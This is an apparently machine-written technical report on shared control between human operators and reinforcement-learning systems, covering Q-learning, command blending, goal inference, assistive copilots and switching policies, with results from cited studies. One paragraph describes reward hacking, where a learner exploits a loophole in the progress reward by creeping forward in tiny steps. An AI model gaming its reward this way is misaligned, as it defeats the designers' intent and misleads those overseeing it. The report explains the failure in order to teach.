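# Shared control between human operators and reinforcement learning systems

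## What an operator and a learning system can share

In shared control, a person and a machine jointly determine what a robot, vehicle or program does next. Engineers have worked on it for half a century, first in undersea work, aviation and industrial robotics. This report covers machines trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program improves through trial and error. The operator is the person who shares responsibility for the task, and the learner is the system that reinforcement learning has trained or is still training.

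*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a robot explores tunnels and similar unfamiliar ground with its own planning software. Debris, a dead end or poor sensing can stop the robot or leave it circling over ground it has already covered. A remote operator watches its progress on a map and can place a waypoint, which the robot travels to before it resumes exploring by itself. In an outdoor trial with twenty participants and a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, the operators also had to accept or reject objects that the robot's cameras had picked out. Reinforcement learning supplies only the rule for when the robot should request help, while the walking and route-finding are conventional.

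### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. At each time step, the learner receives a description of the situation, called the state, and selects one of the available actions. The world then moves to a new state, and the learner receives a number, called the reward, which is high when things went well by the designer's measure. The standard mathematical form of this loop is a Markov decision process, written $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

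Real robots seldom sense enough to meet that condition. For example, a single speed reading cannot show whether a stationary robot paused a second ago or has been stuck for a minute. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the partially observable version of the model, in which the learner receives only an observation of the state, and they give the learner a window of recent observations. The operator is part of the learner's environment, and they count the operator's expertise and whether help would be useful at that moment among the hidden parts of the state.

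A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the odds of each action, for every situation. To compare actions, many algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward, discounted by $\gamma$, that the learner can expect from taking that action and following its policy afterwards. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write it as

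$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s'),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the value of the next state under the policy $\pi$.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with four steps left in its run. Under the basic progress reward that Jiang and colleagues use, it earns +1 for each step that adds new ground to its map and −1 for each step that does not. The left passage adds new ground for two steps and then ends. The right passage begins with a step over rubble that reveals nothing, then opens into a chamber. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is worth $1 + 0.9 - 0.81 - 0.729 = 0.361$ and going right is worth $-1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.439$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the order reverses, to 1.125 for left and −0.125 for right, because the rewards from the chamber are discounted too heavily to offset the step over rubble.

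The robot does not have these numbers at the start. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, builds them up from experience. After each step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\bigr).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $b$ runs over the actions available there. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. If all estimates start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then after one visit to each passage the estimates are 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. A learner that then always takes the action with the highest estimate will keep going left, because the estimate for left settles at 0.361, still above −0.5. It will therefore never map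 the chamber.

So the learner has to explore, which means taking actions that look worse than the best one it has found. The simplest method is to take a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$. At a junction with two passages and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the robot takes the passage that looks worse one time in twenty. Another method, the softmax rule, gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Even with perfectly correct Q-values, it would send this robot left, the wrong way, about a quarter of the time. Errors are therefore expected even when the method is working correctly. In a simulator they waste computing time, but on a physical robot they can break a gripper or wedge the machine in a tunnel, which is one of the main reasons for putting a person beside a learner. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*,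 describe the usual remedy, in which a supervisor takes over when the learner enters a hazardous or unproductive state, and its drawback, which is that somebody has to stay vigilant for as long as training lasts.

Physical experience is slow to collect, so many systems store past transitions in a replay buffer and sample them repeatedly for training. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Q-learning suits this well because its update doesn't depend on who chose the action $a$. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, uses the learner's own next action in its update instead of the best one, so its estimates describe the behaviour that produced the data. Algorithms that can learn from behaviour other than their own are called "off-policy", and *CueLearner* (2025) points out that they allow a human teacher to steer the learner towards valuable experiences that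 it would have been slow to find. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL, a method for training real robots with human takeovers, stores the person's corrections in two buffers, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's current experience.

If the buffer of stored data has few examples of an action, nothing corrects a wrong estimate of its value, and the maximum in the formula will select the estimates that are too high. Jiang and colleagues trained their rule entirely on stored data, more than 99,000 sequences from 134 simulated episodes, so they added a penalty on high Q-values for actions that the data barely cover.

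Even when there is no operator, humans define the reward, choose the problem and decide whether to deploy the result, as Taylor (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*. The reward is harder to write than it looks. Under the +1 and −1 rule above, for example, a learner controlling the robot's legs could creep a few centimetres into new ground at every step and score as well as if it strode through a hall. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call behaviour that exploits such loopholes reward hacking, and they survey methods that replace the hand-written reward with one inferred from people's judgements. In those methods the learner does not wait for the person, who need not be present continuously and is less directly involved than an operator.

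### The operator's roles

An operator can be a partner, a supervisor or a teacher. A partner and the learner both issue commands for the same movement, as when someone steers a robot arm with a joystick while the learner corrects the aim. A supervisor leaves the movement to the machine, watches, and overrides it when needed, which is called an intervention. A teacher gives input meant to change what the learner does later. Teachers can demonstrate the task or give what Najar and Chetouani class as advice, by commenting on the learner's actions or suggesting the next one.

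One person often holds several of these roles within a minute. A supervisor who grabs the controls to save a robot arm from a collision is also teaching if the rescue goes into the replay buffer. But the two jobs require different skills. *HELP* (2026), a system for improving robots after their initial training, divides the human work between a "Teleoperator" and a "Floor Operator" so that two people can oversee twelve robots. The Teleoperator's driving becomes training data, and it has to be consistent as well as successful, whereas a rescue only has to succeed. When inserting a test tube, for example, the Teleoperator has to move slowly during the last stretch and keep the arm high enough for the tube to clear the rim of the hole. Learning to drive like that often takes weeks or months.

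The operator's role also depends on whether the system is training or in use. During training, the learner explores and learns partly from its mistakes, so the operator has to keep those mistakes from doing too much harm and steer the learner towards useful experience. In use, the priority is to perform the task, and in the simplest case the policy no longer changes. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the traditional sequence for robots that learn by copying people: collect demonstrations, train the robot, then deploy it without further human involvement. The alternative keeps a person involved after deployment to override the robot and supply new demonstrations where it fails.

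The tunnel robot falls between these patterns. Jiang and colleagues froze its alert policy, the learned rule for requesting help, before the outdoor trials, so a participant's waypoint changed where the robot went but not the policy. However, waypoints from 27 people in an earlier study had gone into the model of human behaviour that helped generate the training data. Those people's habits therefore shaped what the system learned, even though they had been supervising robots rather than teaching them.

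Robot developers increasingly set out to use operators' interventions as training material. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats the warning signs before a failure, the moment of takeover, the correction and the recovery as separate kinds of training data, to be checked for quality and used for the next version of the policy. An operator who steps in during ordinary use therefore also helps train the robot, though the effect appears only in a later version.

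### Levels of automation

Researchers had terms for dividing work between people and machines long before machines could learn while operating. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) examined the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a ten-level scale for this division. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an action, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. At the highest level, the computer acts and ignores the person. Researchers working on undersea robots in the same period also distinguished sharing control, where the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where one hands the task over completely to the other.

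A single number can't show how the level of automation varies within a system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. On the tunnel robot, cameras and a laser scanner gather information with no human help. Analysis is mostly automatic, though the operator checks the detected objects. The planner chooses the route until the operator places a waypoint. The robot controls the walking entirely. The operator of a robot team may also change this mixture during a mission. The underground search team studied in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) could switch between direct driving, waypoints, autonomy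 under direction and full autonomy.

Discussions of oversight often use two coarser terms. A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot complete an action without them, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Robinson and colleagues' operators were in the loop for reporting finds, because a human reviewed each detection before it went to the scoring server. They were mostly on the loop for exploration. Machine-learning researchers use "human in the loop" much more loosely, for almost any human contribution to training, so the phrase alone gives little information about who can stop which actions.

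All of these schemes describe who does what at a given moment, and they work best when the machine doesn't change. Sheridan's later account of supervisory control includes learning, but only by the human supervisor. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of programmers who supervise AI coding agents, summarizes that account as five stages of the supervisor's work: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. In the "teach" stage, the supervisor gives the machine its instructions. In the "learn" stage, the supervisor reflects on what happened in order to plan better next time.

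Two robots at the same level on any of these scales can differ in what happens after a takeover. Both act alone under a supervisor who can take over, but in one the takeover only ends the incident, while in the other it is also stored in a buffer and used to update the policy. A nervous supervisor who interrupts every fast movement may therefore end up with a slow robot. The level of automation doesn't capture this difference, and both robots behave identically on the day of the takeover. The right level also changes as a robot learns. A division of work that suited it last week may be too cautious this week, or too trusting if new training has made it worse at something it used to do well.

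Shared-control arrangements differ mainly in whose command the machine executes (the person's, the learner's, or a mixture), who decides when control changes hands, and whether the human input changes the learner afterwards. Robotics researchers call a system human-gated if the person decides when to hand over control and agent-gated if the machine does. *UniIntervene++* contrasts one method of each kind, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger. Both descend from DAgger, an algorithm in which an expert supplies the correct action for situations the learner gets into, and both train the learner by imitation instead of reward. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger requests a takeover when a situation appears novel or risky.

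| Arrangement | Whose command the machine executes | Who decides on a handover | Whether human input changes the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick mixed with a fixed policy | A mixture of both | Nobody, as there is no handover | No |
| Tunnel robot of Jiang and colleagues | The planner's, or the operator's waypoint | The operator, sometimes after a request | Not during the mission |
| HG-DAgger | The learner's, then the supervisor's | The supervisor | Yes |
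| ThriftyDAgger | The learner's, then the supervisor's | The machine | Yes |

The human can have less say in one of these questions without having less say in the others. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learning program decides when to interrupt the first, which correction to make and when to hand control back, but a person can still take over from outside as a last safeguard.

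## Blending two commands into one action

When an operator and a learner control the same movement together, the machine has to combine their two commands into one. Roboticists call this shared autonomy, especially when the machine has to work out what the operator is trying to do. Suppose a person is using a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of several cups. Many times a second, the system reads the joystick, estimates which cup the person wants, computes the movement it would make towards that cup by itself, combines this movement with the joystick command, and sends the result to the motors.

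The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted sum. Dragan and Srinivasa developed the approach in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), and Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give its usual form:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{machine}}.$$

The commands $u$ can be speeds, forces or positions. The machine's share of control is $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. Arbitration is the rule that sets $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ can only be 0 or 1, blending becomes switching, where one party at a time has full control.

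The formula works well as long as the machine has predicted the correct cup. Suppose the operator wants the cup on the right and pushes the joystick fully to the right, a command of +1, while the machine predicts the left cup and computes −1. With $\alpha = 0.3$ the arm moves right at only 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it stops, and with $\alpha = 0.7$ it moves left. The operator can't correct this by pushing harder because the joystick is already at its limit. Blending can also fail when both have the same goal. If the operator steers to the right of an obstacle and the machine steers to the left, the sideways parts of their commands can cancel, and the arm then heads straight for the obstacle.

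### Guessing the goal

Many systems estimate the goal with Bayes' rule. They start with equal odds for every candidate and then raise the odds of the goals that best explain each new command. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, do this in a system called BRACE:

$$P(g \mid h_1,\dots,h_t) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{j=1}^{t} e^{-\beta\,\text{cost}(h_j,\,g)}.$$

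Here $h_j$ is the operator's command at step $j$, and the cost measures how far it departs from the best command for reaching goal $g$. The cost is 0.7 times the angle between the two commands, in radians, plus 0.3 times the relative error in the command's strength. Using a larger $\beta$ means assuming that the operator is more accurate. Farhadi and colleagues chose $\beta = 10$ after fitting the model to 1,968 recorded cursor movements.

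Suppose one cup is straight ahead, another is 30 degrees to the right, and the operator pushes 10 degrees to the right at the proper strength. The command is 10 degrees off for the first cup and 20 degrees off for the second, which gives costs of 0.122 and 0.244. The formula then gives the straight-ahead cup a probability of 77 percent, which rises to 92 percent after a second identical command. If the operator has an unsteady hand and wants the cup on the right, the system can become confident in the wrong cup within a fraction of a second. BRACE averages the probabilities over time to soften such jumps. On 194 test movements, its best guess was right 74.6 percent of the time a quarter of the way along the path and 98.7 percent at three quarters. The guess is therefore least accurate at the start, when correct help would save the most effort.

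One remedy is to let $\alpha$ grow with the system's confidence. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, measure confidence by entropy, which is highest when all goals are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Their robot arm picks items out of a bin. It estimates which item the operator wants from the joystick and from where the operator's eyes rest on the screen. Leaving rotation aside, a planner then looks for the arm position $p$ that minimises

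$$\hat H\,\lVert p-p_{\text{human}}\rVert^2 + (1-\hat H)\sum_i b_i\,\lVert p-g_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat H$ is the entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $b_i$ is the probability that the operator wants the item at position $g_i$. Apart from limits on speed and obstacles, the solution is the linear blend again, with $\alpha = 1-\hat H$ and the machine aiming at the probability-weighted average of the items' positions. That average can be a poor target. If two of six items are equally likely and the other four have dropped out, $\hat H$ is 0.39, so $\alpha$ is already 0.61, and the machine pulls towards the empty spot halfway between the two.

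In tests with 20 participants, this method took 4.40 seconds on average to retrieve an item. Two earlier methods, which adjust the machine's help according to distance to the target, took 11.22 and 24.70 seconds. Genua and colleagues did not test unassisted control or their own method without eye tracking, so we don't know how much eye tracking contributed. Their planner uses model predictive control, which works out the next few movements from a model of the arm, and does not use reinforcement learning.

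BRACE, by contrast, learns $\alpha$ by reinforcement learning. Its network receives the probabilities of all the goals, not just the most likely one, and information about the surroundings. The same rewards also train the goal estimator. In a cursor task with 12 participants, $\alpha$ averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clear. Participants reached the target in 98.3 percent of trials, compared with 72.1 percent unassisted and 86.8 percent when they set $\alpha$ themselves. Farhadi and colleagues also prove that the best $\alpha$ falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles leave less room, although the second result follows almost directly from their assumption that help is worth more in tight spaces.

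In a separate test of BRACE, the planner that supplied the machine's commands succeeded in every run by itself, while the blend succeeded in 98.2 percent. Blending did better only when Farhadi and colleagues weakened the planner. The weakened versions succeeded in 63 to 82 percent of runs alone and in 90 to 94 percent with blending.

### Assistance without a list of goals

Both of these systems need a list of possible goals and a model of how people steer towards each one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to work without either of these or a model of the vehicle's physics. Reddy (2018), in *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, a companion article for general readers, gives the example of a drone pilot who is tracking a herd of animals and decides mid-flight to focus on one that looks injured, a goal that a designer is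 unlikely to have listed.

The learner, called the copilot, receives the operator's current command along with the usual sensor measurements, and learns a Q-value for each action in this combined state. Designers write part of the reward in advance, such as a penalty for speed and tilt. The rest is a large positive or negative number given at the end of each attempt, depending on what the operator wanted. If attempts in which the operator pressed "left" tend to succeed when the vehicle goes left, the copilot learns a higher Q-value for going left when the operator presses "left". The copilot does not need an explicit representation of the goal, because its Q-values come to reflect the goal through the operator's commands.

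Always taking the action with the highest Q-value would ignore the operator too often. People steer by watching what their last command did, so their commands get worse if the machine keeps doing something else. The copilot therefore executes the action closest to the operator's command among those that are good enough. To decide which ones are, it first subtracts the lowest Q-value from all the others, giving $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \min_b Q(s,b)$. An action qualifies if

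$$Q'(s,a) \;\ge\; (1-\tau)\,\max_b Q'(s,b).$$

The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the tolerance for imperfect commands. At $\tau = 0$ only the best action qualifies, and at $\tau = 1$ the operator has full control. Reddy and colleagues call this number $\alpha$, but raising it gives the operator more control, while raising the blending weight above gives the operator less.

Suppose the Q-values are −10 for left, −4 for straight and −2 for right, so the shifted values are 0, 6 and 8, and the operator asks for straight. At a tolerance of 0.3, the threshold is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so straight qualifies and the vehicle goes straight. At 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so only right qualifies and the copilot turns right instead.

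Without the shift, the rule would fail on negative Q-values. At a tolerance of 0.3, the threshold would be 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4, which none of the three actions reaches. But the shift also makes the threshold depend on the worst available action, so one very bad option makes the rule more lenient towards other poor actions. If the vehicle could also reverse, with a Q-value of −50, the shifted values would be 40 for left, 46 for straight and 48 for right. At a tolerance of 0.2, the threshold would be 38.4, so even left would now qualify.

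Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The player can see the flags, but the copilot has no information about where they are. With a simulated pilot that was slow to change its actions, the copilot raised the success rate from 15.0 to 28.7 percent and cut crashes from 75.0 to 18.6 percent. Alone, the copilot succeeded in only 2.6 percent of attempts.

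Twelve people then played 30 rounds by themselves and 30 with a copilot, at a tolerance of 0.6. Each person's copilot had trained first without a human and then on data from that person's play. With the copilot, every participant succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. An analysis of variance gave F(1,11) = 165 for successes and 260 for crashes, both with p < 0.0001. Participants found the copilot especially useful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft, which slowed the descent.

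Four people also had to land a real drone on a pad with the drone's camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The pilot knew which object to face but saw only the view from the drone, which made the pad hard to find. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object to face. The teams again succeeded more often and crashed less often than the pilots alone (F(1,3) = 44.1 for successes and 62.3 for crashes, p < 0.01), though four people is a very small sample. In this experiment the tolerance was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so control in effect switched between the pilot and the copilot. Pilots turned the drone towards the object and then left the flying to the copilot.

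In both studies, the teams succeeded more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more often. The copilot alone may have crashed less because it had no information about where to land and so rarely tried. In simulation, it crashed in just 15.6 percent of attempts, but more than 80 percent of its attempts ended with neither a crash nor a successful landing.

### Adding a correction to the operator's command

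The copilot of Reddy and colleagues picks from a short list of actions, six in the game and 18 on the drone, but throttles and joysticks move continuously. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, use a copilot that adds a learned correction, called a residual, to whatever the operator commands:

$$a = a_h + a_r.$$

If the operator gives a thrust of 0.2 during a steep fall and the copilot adds 0.5, the engine runs at 0.7. The copilot trains to keep its corrections small while still meeting a minimum standard of safety:

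$$\min_{\pi_r}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_r\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_r) > d.$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the copilot's policy, $J$ is its expected total reward, and $d$ is the minimum required value of $J$. The reward penalises crashing and flying out of bounds but does not depend on where the operator wants to go. If safety were the only requirement, the copilot could meet it by cancelling every command and holding the vehicle still. During training, a multiplier gives more weight to safety while $J$ is below $d$ and more weight to keeping corrections small once $J$ is above it. These residuals correct the operator's commands, unlike residuals trained on a supervisor's takeovers, which correct the robot's actions.

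Sixteen people flew the lander with this copilot and with a dummy that changed nothing, without knowing which was which. With the copilot, they succeeded in 90 percent of rounds on average. Schaff and Walter put the success rates of Reddy and colleagues' participants at 30 to 80 percent, though the two versions of the game differ in their controls and in how sturdy the lander's legs are. The copilot also helped when the task changed from landing to reaching a point in the air, which it hadn't been trained to do. Results were weaker on a harder task with a simulated drone. Of 16 participants, 7 significantly improved their success rate and 11 crashed significantly less. The copilot often overrode participants' commands in order to steady the drone, and more rounds ran out of time.

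### Steering a pretrained robot

The copilots described so far each had to learn their own task or vehicle from scratch. Robot developers can now start from vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and put out arm movements. These models do well in familiar scenes but often fail when objects have moved or the instruction has changed. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blend an operator's commands with the output of such a model without any retraining. Whenever the operator's joystick is still, the model has full control. When the joystick moves, one of three rules sets $\alpha$. Takeover sets it to 0, equal blending sets it to 0.5, and the cosine rule makes it depend on the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

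$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}.$$

The value of $\alpha$ is 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0.002 when they are directly opposed. An operator can therefore stop a wrong movement by steering straight against it. Under equal blending, the two commands might only cancel out.

Fourteen people tried the rules in simulation, and thirteen of them also used a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam.

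| Who controls the arm | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Time with human input, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Cosine rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% |

In simulation, equal blending was no better than steering by hand. Its workload was also high, which Zhou and colleagues think was probably because a task required the operator to make a long movement directly against the model's. The same conflict would also reduce success. On the real arm, takeover, a form of switching, had the highest success rate.

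How much sharing control helps depends on how well the operator and the model each perform alone. The model alone failed nearly every time on the tasks in the table, so a person could add a lot. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the model alone completed 91.3 percent of the steps, and an operator using the cosine rule raised this only to 94.9 percent. On another set of simulated tasks, an expert operator had little room to improve, succeeding 98.8 percent of the time by hand, and succeeded less often when sharing control, at 92.6 to 97.4 percent. But successful runs took 46 seconds by hand and 11 to 13 seconds with the model's help.

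### When the operator has only two keys

People with severe paralysis may be able to give only a few signals, such as left and right from a switch beside the head. *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input into High-dimensional Control* (Rabiee, Ghafoori and colleagues, 2025) describes ARAS, a system that turns three inputs (left, right and no signal) into seven actions: moving in four directions, holding still, grasping and releasing. ARAS locates the cups and bins on a table with a camera and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the target from the last four steps. A network trained with Q-learning then picks the action. If no target reaches a probability of 0.8, the system mainly follows the person's signal or holds still. The reward combines progress towards the estimated target, agreement with the person's signal, and completion of the task.

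ARAS trained on 50,000 simulated episodes with artificial users, some of whom changed their minds midway. Then 23 healthy people used a real robotic arm to move cups into bins, 30 times in each of three modes. They succeeded in 92.9 percent of trials with ARAS and 86.5 percent with manual control, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.086), but ARAS was significantly faster and required significantly fewer inputs.

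The third mode reached 95.6 percent, but although participants believed it was fully autonomous, a hidden professional was driving the arm. The study therefore has no autonomy baseline, a result for the same machine doing the same task with no operator. When steering by hand, participants also had separate keys for moving forward and back, grasping and releasing, while ARAS left them only two keys. With ARAS, participants did at least roughly as well with two keys as they did by hand with the full set. No people with paralysis took part, so how well ARAS would work for them is unknown.

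### Sense of control and responsibility

Operators don't always prefer the arrangement that performs best. Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience controlling robot arms. On the real arm, sharing control cut his completion time by 15.5 percent without reducing his success. Yet he ranked unassisted control first and rated its workload at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the three sharing rules.

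The amount of assistance may matter less to people than whether it moves the arm where they want. In the bin-picking study, participants rated their feeling of control at 5.65 out of 7 with the gaze-informed method, in which the machine's average share was 0.68. Their rating was not significantly different, at 5.80, for a method that had the right target from the start and in which the machine's share was only 0.23. A third method, which could pull the arm towards the wrong item, scored 3.10, and Genua and colleagues report that participants often described its help as abrupt and unintuitive.

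Responsibility is harder to settle. The 2025 review by Farhadi and colleagues argues that keeping the human as leader of the team preserves accountability, but a blended movement may be one that neither party commanded. In the obstacle example above, either command alone would have avoided the obstacle, but averaging them caused the collision. The operator can fairly say that the arm did not follow the command, and the machine's designers can say that its own path was clear. An investigator would need a record of both commands and of $\alpha$ at every step. The person who chose the arbitration rule would then be as accountable as the operator.

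### Simulated operators

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people are willing to sit through. Schaff and Walter's copilots, for example, trained for 100 million time steps. Designers therefore use a simulated operator for most or all of the training, and the copilot's behaviour depends heavily on how they build that simulated operator.

Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, show how blending commands can go wrong. In haptic shared control, the operator and the robot both apply force to the same tool, and the sum of the two forces moves it. The task was to guide a simulated surgical instrument along a path and around an obstacle. Some robot policies trained with a simple simulated operator that pulled the instrument along the path like a damped spring. Others trained with a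 second learning agent, and the two adapted to each other. Two people then took the place of these simulated operators.

The operators completed every run with the policies trained on the spring. Success fell to 90 percent for one of the three learning algorithms and to 70 percent for another when the policies were trained alongside a second learner. It stayed at 100 percent for the third, which had an explicit safety constraint. In the worst case, the robot's force opposed the operator's 99.7 percent of the time when both were pushing, compared with 68.8 percent for the same algorithm trained on the spring. Two learners that train together can develop behaviour that works only with each other. The evidence is thin because there were only two operators and ten runs per policy, and Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the operators' forces because their input device could not measure them.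 Completing a run also did not guarantee safety, since two of the three spring-trained policies spent an average of about 2 percent of the time in collision with the obstacle.

Schaff and Walter found the same dependence on the simulated operator. In their drone task, a copilot trained with a sluggish pilot cut that pilot's crash rate from 23.4 to 0.8 percent, but the success rate also fell, from 67.6 to 6.0 percent, because the copilot stabilised the drone so strongly that it rarely reached the target. Their best simulated operators imitated real beginners, including their mistakes. On Lunar Lander, these imitations crashed in 99.6 percent of rounds when flying alone, 98.8 percent with a copilot trained with the sluggish pilot, and 1.5 percent with a copilot trained with the imitations. But the imitations stay the same throughout training, whereas real people change how they steer as they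 get used to the copilot.

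## Deciding who acts at each step

Under the takeover rule that Zhou and colleagues tested, the operator chose when to take full control. A switching policy instead decides at every step whether the person or the machine acts.

In the simplest version of this problem, which researchers call learning to defer, a program either answers a question itself or passes it to an expert. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), Madras and colleagues were the first to frame the problem, and did so by including the expert's decisions in the loss that the program minimises. Consulting the expert is worthwhile if it reduces the expected error by more than the expert's fee. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) derives this condition for numerical predictions. If the program's expected error on a case is 0.30 and the expert's is 0.10, the program should consult the expert only if the fee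 is below 0.20.

The fee therefore greatly affects the team's accuracy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model answers queries or sends them to an expert who may have a backlog. As the cost of keeping queries waiting rose, the system deferred less and its accuracy fell from 91.27 to 81.06 percent. In a separate test of the expert's fee, the system stopped deferring once a review cost 3, because accepting the model's answer never had an expected cost above 2. Its accuracy was then the model's own 67.83 percent.

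In these problems, deferring on one query doesn't change the next one, but in driving, whoever steers now determines where the car will be at the next decision. Handing over the wheel also takes effort.

### Two layers of choice

Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes*, split each step into two layers. In the first, the switching policy looks at the state $s_t$ and at who held control a moment ago, $d_{t-1}$, and picks who acts now, $d_t$. That party then chooses the action $a_t$ by its own policy. In the second layer, the environment responds to the action and moves to a new state. Over $L$ steps, the team pays

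$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\bigl[\,c_e(s_t,a_t)+c_c(d_t)+c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})\,\bigr].$$

The first term is the environment cost, such as damage to the car. The second is the cost of having the chosen party in control. Designers can raise this cost for the human to reduce human effort, or for the machine if people want to do most of the driving themselves. The third is the cost of switching control, which is zero if the same party stays in control.

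Suppose a road has easy and hard stretches. On each hard step, the expected accident penalty is 10 if the machine drives and 2 if the human drives. On easy steps, the accident penalties are equal. Human driving adds an effort penalty of 1 on every step, and each switch in either direction adds 5. If the machine is driving when a hard stretch of $n$ steps begins, leaving it in control gives a total penalty of $10n$, while switching to the human and back afterwards gives $3n+10$. The machine should therefore keep driving if the stretch is one step long (10 against 13), but the human should take over if it is two (16 against 20).

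Returning control to the machine at the first easy step can also be a mistake. When easy steps fall between two hard stretches that both call for human control, giving them to the machine reduces the penalty by 1 per step but requires two more switches, which together add 10. The human should therefore keep control if the gap is shorter than ten steps.

Suppose the human is already driving when a single hard step comes up, with a long easy road beyond it. Keeping the human for that step and then handing back to the machine gives a total penalty of 3 + 5 = 8. Handing over to the machine at once gives 5 + 10 = 15. So the human should take this step, although the machine should have taken it if the machine had been driving. The road is the same in both cases, so the state has to include who last held control.

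A rule that looks only one step ahead does badly on this road. At a hard step it switches to the human, even if the road becomes easy again right afterwards, because 3 for the human plus 5 for the switch is less than 10 for the machine. At every easy step after that, it keeps the human because 1 for the human is less than 5 for a switch, so it never returns control to the machine.

The team can avoid this by planning backwards from the end of the journey, a method called dynamic programming. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards when $d$ was the last to hold control. Then

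$$v_t(s,d)=\min_{d'}\Bigl[c_c(d')+c_x(d',d)+\sum_a p_{d'}(a\mid s)\Bigl(c_e(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d')\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $p_{d'}(a\mid s)$ is the probability that party $d'$ takes action $a$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the environment then moves to $s'$. After the last step there is nothing left to pay, so the calculation starts from zero and fills in each earlier step from the one after it. The term $v_{t+1}(s',d')$ is what the short-sighted rule lacks. It includes the later cost of getting control back from whoever receives it now.

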